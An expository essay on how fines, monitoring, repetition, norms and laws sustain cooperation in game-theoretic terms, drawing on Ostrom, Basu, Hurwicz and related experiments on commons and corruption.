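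**Clear membership** determines whether cooperation benefits the group. If four outsiders can also take equal shares of the fund in the four-player public goods game, each token returns 0.2 to the giver instead of 0.4, so the penalty needed to make her give rises from 0.6 to 0.8 per token. The four members together get back only 0.8 for each token they give. If all of them give 20, each ends with 16, less than if nobody had given anything. A large enough penalty can still make members give, but the group loses by giving until it keeps the outsiders out.

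**Monitoring** raises the chance of detection, but somebody has to want to do it. In some of the communities Ostrom studied, it was a by-product of using the resource. When farmers take turns to irrigate, the next farmer waits nearby for the water and will notice if the current one takes too long. The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved to a new spot each day. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the boat whose turn it was. In the Swiss village of Törbel, villagers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced this limit kept half of the fines, which gave him a reason to keep looking, as in the inspection game.

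Monitoring also affects beliefs. Many people will follow a rule if they are confident that most others do, and a monitor who finds few offences gives them that confidence. This matters most when a penalty has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, because a player in a Stag Hunt cooperates only if she is sure enough that the others will. But a monitor who finds many offences and does nothing about them may be worse than no monitor at all.

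**Graduated sanctions** look too weak by the earlier thresholds. Suppose refusing gains a group member 2, and the group fines her 1 for a first offence and 3 for each later one. A selfish member gains 1 by refusing once, but would lose 1 each time she refused again. So every member can profit from one offence, which a flat fine of 3 would prevent. Ostrom thought this was often worth accepting. A small fine shows the offender that others noticed, and assures everyone else that they would notice again. A heavy fine for someone who made a mistake or faced an emergency may cause lasting resentment.

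A fine that rises with each offence is harder to mistake for a price. Parents in Haifa could pick up their children late as often as they liked for 10 shekels each time, whereas parents in Asnières-sur-Seine risked losing their child's place.

**Giving users a say in the rules** can help because they may know things that officials don't, such as when the fish spawn or which field dries out first. They may also be more willing to obey a rule they see as legitimate, meaning one made or enforced by someone with the right to do so.

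Two experiments test the effect of legitimacy separately from that of local knowledge. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman let students playing a Prisoner's Dilemma vote on a fine for refusing to cooperate when the other player cooperated. Sometimes a computer overrode the vote and decided whether the fine would apply. The fine raised cooperation more when players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. The difference held among people who had voted the same way, so it wasn't just that cooperative groups had voted for the fine.

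In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) tested whether an enforcer's legitimacy affects cooperation. In their public goods game, 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives played in groups with one monitor who could punish the others. Some groups elected their monitor, and others got one by lottery. The farmers cooperated more under elected monitors, although both kinds had the same powers.

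### Tests of the principles

Ostrom derived her principles from a modest number of cases, and a feature that successful communities share may not be why they succeeded. A prosperous, trusting village might find it easier both to protect its forest and to hold meetings about it.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 later studies and found the principles well supported. They also split three of the principles in two. For example, they separated clear boundaries around the users from clear boundaries around the resource, since a village may know exactly who its fishers are but not where its fish are. Most of the studies were observational, so they have the same difficulty establishing cause and effect.

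Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users in *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005). They found that forests were in better condition where groups monitored regularly, whether or not the group was formally organized or had close social ties. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld combined a laboratory game with forest records from 49 groups in Ethiopia. Groups with more members who cooperated if others did had healthier forests, partly because these members spent more time on patrol. Monitoring therefore depends on members' willingness to cooperate as well as supporting it.

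*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough et al., 2021) reports the strongest test of a single principle, a set of randomized trials in six countries. Governments and charities introduced monitoring by residents in 400 communities and left 347 others as they were. Most of the 400 took it up and kept it going for the year of the study. Use of the shared resources fell, and residents became more satisfied and better informed, though all the effects were modest. Monitoring can therefore help even when outsiders propose it, but a year is too short to show whether residents will continue after the outsiders leave.

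## Changing the game and playing within it

Two neighbours may clear a shared path for years without a fine, a monitor or a payment, because each would lose the other's help by stopping. Kollock classifies this as a strategic solution, one that leaves the game unchanged, since nobody has altered what a day's work is worth to them. But the threat to stop helping works much like a fine, and some economists argue that every fine is a threat of the same kind.

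### Cooperation in an unchanged game

In an earlier example, two players each contribute until the other refuses once, and then never contribute again. This strategy, which Lahno (2016) calls TRIGGER in *Norms as Equilibria*, deters refusal if there is at least an even chance of another round.

If the players meet again with probability *d* after each round, a payoff one round ahead is weighted by *d*, a payoff two rounds ahead by *d*², and so on. Two TRIGGER players then each expect 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + ... = 2/(1 - *d*). Their threat is credible because once both players expect refusal for ever, neither can gain by contributing.

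With a weight of 0.75, two TRIGGER players expect 8 each. If the only alternative is to refuse in every round, the choice between the two strategies looks like this:

| Weight of 0.75 | Other plays TRIGGER | Other always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays TRIGGER** | 8, 8 | -1, 4 |
| **Always refuses** | 4, -1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Stag Hunt, although the payoffs in each round have not changed. Bruns takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms the general point that repetition gives a Prisoner's Dilemma the payoff structure of a Stag Hunt. As in any Stag Hunt, a player needs some confidence that the other will cooperate, but she needs less as future rounds matter more.

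| Weight of the next round | Payoff if both play TRIGGER | Confidence needed in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 6% |

A player using TRIGGER never forgives a mistake. A player using tit for tat, a milder strategy, contributes first and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Someone who refuses once against tit for tat and then goes back to contributing gains 2 in the round she refuses but loses 3 in the next, when she gets -1 instead of 2. That loss deters her only if *d* is at least two thirds, which is a higher threshold than TRIGGER requires.

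Repetition creates many other equilibria. If the players care enough about the future, they could take turns contributing, which gives each an average of 1.5 per round. Or one could contribute every time while the other skips every third round, for averages of 1 and about 2.7 respectively. The threat of permanent refusal can sustain either arrangement, and constant refusal remains an equilibrium. Lahno points out that game theory does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. A social norm can, but the resulting equilibrium may be unfair.

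At a weight of 0.75, the cooperation that a player expects after the current round is worth 6. She loses this if she refuses to contribute, so the threat resembles a fine of 6 for refusing while the other player contributes, except that the fine consists entirely of what the other player will do.

### Rules that set the payoffs

Ordinary fines seem different because they come from a rule. The economist Douglass North gave the best-known statement of this view in 1990, and *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) takes it as a starting point. North called institutions "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction" and compared them to the written and unwritten rules of a team sport. On this view, the rules come first, and people then play as well as they can within them. In the earlier calculations for fines, a penalty of 2.5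 likewise produced a new payoff table, and the players then responded to it.

Muthoo and Shepsle make the idea precise by starting with a game that contains everything the players could physically do. An institution "prunes" this game by removing some options. If only one option remains at some point, the player must take it, and if several remain, she may take any of them.

People sometimes take options that the rules have removed. In 1890, the minority in the US House of Representatives was blocking business by refusing to answer the roll call, so that too few members counted as present. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, told the clerk to count everyone he could see in the chamber. Neither the rules nor precedent allowed this, but the majority supported him, and within weeks the House changed its rules to allow it.

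Reed's move exists only in the full game, where its consequences depend on how the other members respond. Muthoo and Shepsle therefore define rule breaking as taking an option that is in the full game but not in the pruned one. Under this definition, the rules alone don't explain why people usually stay within the pruned game. We also need to know what would happen to them if they took an option outside it.

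### Enforcers as players

Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, describe a single "Game of Life" that includes all people and everything they could physically do. Passing a law, buying a weapon and recruiting allies are all moves in this game, and no move can change the game itself. A law against theft, for example, does not affect anyone's ability to pick up an object or anyone else's ability to lock the thief in a cell.

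They credit this perspective to the economist Ken Binmore, who based a theory of justice on it in 1994. In that theory, ideas of fairness help people settle on one of the many equilibria of the game of life.

Passing a law does not change the set of Nash equilibria if utilities depend only on physical outcomes and the law conveys no new information. Mailath and colleagues give the example of a tax of 12.27 percent of income. Suppose everyone pays it because judges would jail anyone who didn't, and judges and jailers do their part because others would punish them if they didn't. This behavior would still be an equilibrium if no legislature had passed the tax.

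That sounds far-fetched, but Mailath and colleagues give historical cases in which law and behavior came apart:

- After the United States took California from Mexico, people there went on applying Mexican law for a long time, although it was no longer in force.
- Connecticut long had a law against selling and using contraceptives, and shops sold them openly.
- During the Second World War, the United States imprisoned native-born Japanese Americans and took their property. The Constitution guaranteed due process, but the courts acted as if it said something else.

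In *The Republic of Beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2018) makes a similar argument with a smaller game. He adds a third player to a Prisoner's Dilemma, an enforcer who either ignores refusals or fines each refuser 2. The third number in each cell is the enforcer's payoff.

| | Enforcer lets refusals pass | Enforcer fines refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| **One cooperates, one refuses** | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
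| **Both refuse** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

The game has two equilibria in which no one randomizes. In one, both players refuse to cooperate and the enforcer does not fine them, while in the other, both cooperate and the enforcer would fine anyone who refused. Both equilibria exist before anyone passes a law. Basu argues that a law works as a focal point, something that stands out and helps people guess what others will do. If a new law leads the players to expect fines for refusing and the enforcer to expect cooperation, they move from the bad equilibrium to the good one.

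A weakness of the example is that the good equilibrium holds only because the enforcer has to decide without knowing what the players did. Once someone has refused, he gets 2 by letting it pass and only 1 by imposing the fine. If he could see the players' choices before acting, he would never fine anyone. The players would know this, and both would refuse.

Odorović (2020), reviewing Basu's book, also asks why a police officer with these payoffs would enforce the law. Basu suggests that someone higher up would punish him if he didn't. Odorović replies that the model should then include the officer's loss from that punishment. If he lost 1.5 by letting a refusal pass, he would have 0.5 left and would prefer to impose the fine. Odorović doubts that the officer could face such a loss without a law, and concludes that the law must change payoffs after all.

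She is right that the law matters in practice, since superiors are unlikely to agree by accident on which neglected duties to punish. But her objection does not refute the claim about equilibria, because the officer loses 1.5 when his superiors punish him, and they could do that without a law. The difficulty for Basu is that the superiors also need a reason to punish him.

### Who guards the guardians?

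Leonid Hurwicz devoted his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), to this problem. He distinguishes the game that a legislature wants people to play from the "true game", which also includes illegal choices. He argues that the claim sometimes made that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself, because no player can gain by changing her choice, covers only the legal choices. In the contribution game with a penalty of 2.5, contributing is the dominant legal choice, but a player does better if she can refuse and bribe the collector with 1.

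If each guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz describes several ways in which it can:

- **Physical devices:** a car park can have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit.
- **People who care about the rules:** some judges and officials have ethical standards that rule out corruption, along with enough power or respect to discipline others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors".
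- **Voters:** citizens can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt officers, so the people at the bottom of the chain are also at the top.
- **Ambition:** in one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting. The officials did not hold elected office, but the arrests advanced their careers.

Three guards can also watch one another in a circle, without a fourth to watch them. Each is responsible for reporting the next for neglecting her duty. A guard loses 1 by doing her job, and loses 3 by neglecting it if the guard watching her is doing his. She does her job if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that he is doing his.

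However, a circle in which all three neglect their duty is also an equilibrium, since nobody then reports anyone. Hurwicz's circle works because he assumes that watching succeeds. Without that assumption, the circle still avoids an endless chain of guards, but the guards face a coordination problem, which Basu's focal points would help them solve. Hurwicz also accepts that some rules can't take hold in some societies, and suggests Prohibition in the United States as an example.

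### Rules that are also equilibria

The philosopher Francesco Guala tries to combine the two views in *Understanding Institutions* (2016), where he describes an institution as a set of rules in equilibrium. An outside observer sees a stable pattern, such as two groups of herders who each graze their animals on their own side of a river. The herders follow a rule to stay on their own side. The rule states each herder's part in the equilibrium, and herders keep to it because the others do.

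On Guala's account, a fine that nobody has reason to collect is only a written rule, not an institution. A pattern of behavior is also not an institution unless people use a rule to guide it. The account adds to the rules view an explanation of why people comply, and to the equilibrium view an explanation of how they know which equilibrium they are in.

Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, argues that norms can create new equilibria, as well as pick one from the original game, by prescribing how players respond to a signal. His main example is traffic lights. Adding them to the game between drivers at a crossing produces a larger game in which stopping at red and going at green is an equilibrium. Theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and Gintis compares the source of the signals to a choreographer.

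The Chicken game from the first section shows the gain. Each player gets 4 if both contribute and 0 if both refuse, while a lone contributor gets 1 and the other player gets 6. Without a signal, players who cannot tell their roles apart contribute with probability one third in equilibrium, and each expects a payoff of 2. If a norm lets whoever arrived first refuse and requires the other to contribute, neither gains by disobeying, since the first would get 4 instead of 6 and the other 0 instead of 1. When the two are equally likely to arrive first, each expects 3.5. In Gintis's similar explanation of respect for property, the person already in possession defends it and the newcomer backs down.

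No signal can do this in a single round of the contribution game, because each player does better by refusing, whatever the signal and whatever the other player does. A norm of contributing needs repetition, a sanction or a change in what people value. Gintis allows for a change in values. He argues that when the choreographer has incomplete information, a norm works only if people are disposed to follow it even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. His traffic example also depends on "a sufficiently effective surveillance system", which again raises the question of who monitors the people running it.

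### Was it ever a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Bicchieri held that a norm can transform a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game. If people follow norms at a cost, another objection is that the payoffs in game theory are supposed to include everything a player cares about. On this objection, if a player would feel bad about exploiting a contributor, her payoffs were those of a Stag Hunt all along, and the norm did not transform the game.

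The usual reply is that the label applies to the material payoffs. We can state this more carefully with Hurwicz's term "game form", which, like Weibull's game protocol, leaves out the players' preferences. Legislation can change the game form directly, but a change in preferences leaves it unchanged. This distinction lets us compare three remedies for the contribution game.

| | Material payoffs of one round | Utilities of one round |
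|---|---|---|
| **A fine that someone collects** | Change | Change |
| **A social norm** | Stay the same | Change |
| **Repetition** | Stay the same | Stay the same |

So far the disagreement is only about words. Someone who reserves "Prisoner's Dilemma" for games with payoffs measured in utility can say that the norm gave people a different game with the same money at stake. Researchers can still test whether a norm changed something by changing what people expect of one another while keeping the money the same.

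The objection is stronger against anyone who infers the utilities from the cooperation, since those utilities cannot then explain the cooperation. Krupka and Weber avoid this problem by collecting ratings of norms separately.

Changes in utility also limit the argument that laws cannot alter the game of life. Mailath and colleagues explicitly assume that utilities do not depend on the law. They think it "undoubtedly correct to some extent" that a law can make people feel guilty about breaking it, but set this aside to study the simpler case. According to Odorović, Basu also concedes late in his book that people may feel "pangs of conscience" once a law exists. If so, a new law can create an equilibrium that did not exist before.

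One could still treat the change in preferences as part of a larger process, as Ross, Stirling and Tummolini (2024) do in *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games*. Economists tend to derive norms from individual preferences, while many sociologists treat norms as facts that people find around them and that can outlast the preferences of any one generation. Ross and colleagues model both views. In their model, people first influence one another's preferences through their social ties, which determines the game they then play. But the influence stage is not a game among players with fixed utilities, so the result about unchanging equilibria does not extend to it.

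### Where the predictions differ

When enforcement is reliable, it makes no difference which view we take. If officials would apply any fine that parliament passed, we can say that a fine of 2.5 lowers the payoff from exploiting a contributor from 4 to 1.5, or that it moves citizens and officials to another equilibrium of a larger game. Both descriptions imply that the players contribute. The same is true of the promises that Jackson and Wilkie studied, because making a promise is a move in the two-stage game and also changes the payoffs of its second stage.

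The views make different predictions when the enforcers' incentives change but the fine does not. If enforcers are treated as machines that apply the rules, as Basu says they are in traditional law and economics, compliance should stay the same. If they are players, compliance should fall when enforcement becomes more burdensome for them or their superiors stop caring about it. The inspection game is a simple example, because its rate of violations depends on the inspector's payoffs.

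*Republic of Beliefs* (Dasgupta and Radoniqi, 2021) tested this with 288 students in Kosovo, where people widely regard the courts as corrupt. An official owed a citizen a service but could demand a bribe for it. The citizen could refuse at a high cost to herself, pay quietly, or pay and report the bribe. When the experimenters discovered a bribe, they imposed a fine automatically.

In one version, both the official and the citizen were liable. In another, only the official was liable, and the citizen got her money back if the bribe came to light. This gave her a reason to report it, and significantly fewer officials demanded bribes. The researchers then added a judge to this version. The official could offer the judge money, and the judge could raise the chance that the bribe stayed hidden to 80 percent. Demands for bribes rose back to about the level when both sides were liable, and citizens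 reported less.

The judge kept any money offered whether or not he granted the favour, so a self-interested judge had no reason to prefer either choice. Honest and corrupt judging were both equilibria. Dasgupta and Radoniqi conclude that the students' beliefs about Kosovo's courts led them to the corrupt one.

The experiment is good evidence that a law's effect depends on what its enforcers are free to do. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, which the researchers did not measure. Adding the judge gave officials a real way to escape the fine, so some of the rise in bribery could have occurred in any country. A clearer test would be to run the same game in a country where people trust judges. If bribery stayed low there, the payoffs could not explain the difference between the two countries.

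The two views also lead to different remedies for laws that fail. One of Basu's examples is India's system of subsidized food, in which 54 percent of the grain failed to reach the intended recipients in 2004-05, and 44 percent still did three years later. Someone who thinks only about the rules might raise the fine for shopkeepers who sell the grain elsewhere. On Basu's account, a higher fine does nothing if inspectors ignore the sales and their superiors ignore the inspectors, so reform has to begin with someone who would be worse off for ignoring violations.

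An arrangement held together by beliefs alone can also collapse suddenly, without any change in the rules or in anyone's strength, as soon as enough people expect others to stop complying. In ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper but languish*, Basu recalls David Hume's remark that a tyrant has little power as a single man and depends on people's opinions, including their opinions about others. Some people who do not believe in caste follow its rules because they fear ostracism, and those who ostracize them may fear the same.

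Powers argues in *The institutional approach for modeling the evolution of human societies* that most institutions change gradually. The rules for sharing irrigation water in southern Spain, for example, developed by trial and error over about a thousand years. He therefore objects to equilibrium models in which groups change by chance and the more successful ones replace the rest, because these models predict long periods of stability followed by abrupt jumps. He prefers Hurwicz's 1996 idea that members of a group bargain in a political game whose outcomes are the rules of their economic game. Other rules govern the bargaining, and so on, until the sequence ends with things nobody can change, such as the laws of physics.

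The Spanish case counts against models in which only competition between groups can move a society to a new equilibrium, but not against Basu's version, where an announcement can change what people expect of one another within a single group. Each of the irrigators' small adjustments could have been both a political bargain and a short step from one equilibrium to the next. To tell which description explains more, a historian would have to find cases in which the irrigators agreed on a new rule but did not expect one another to follow it.
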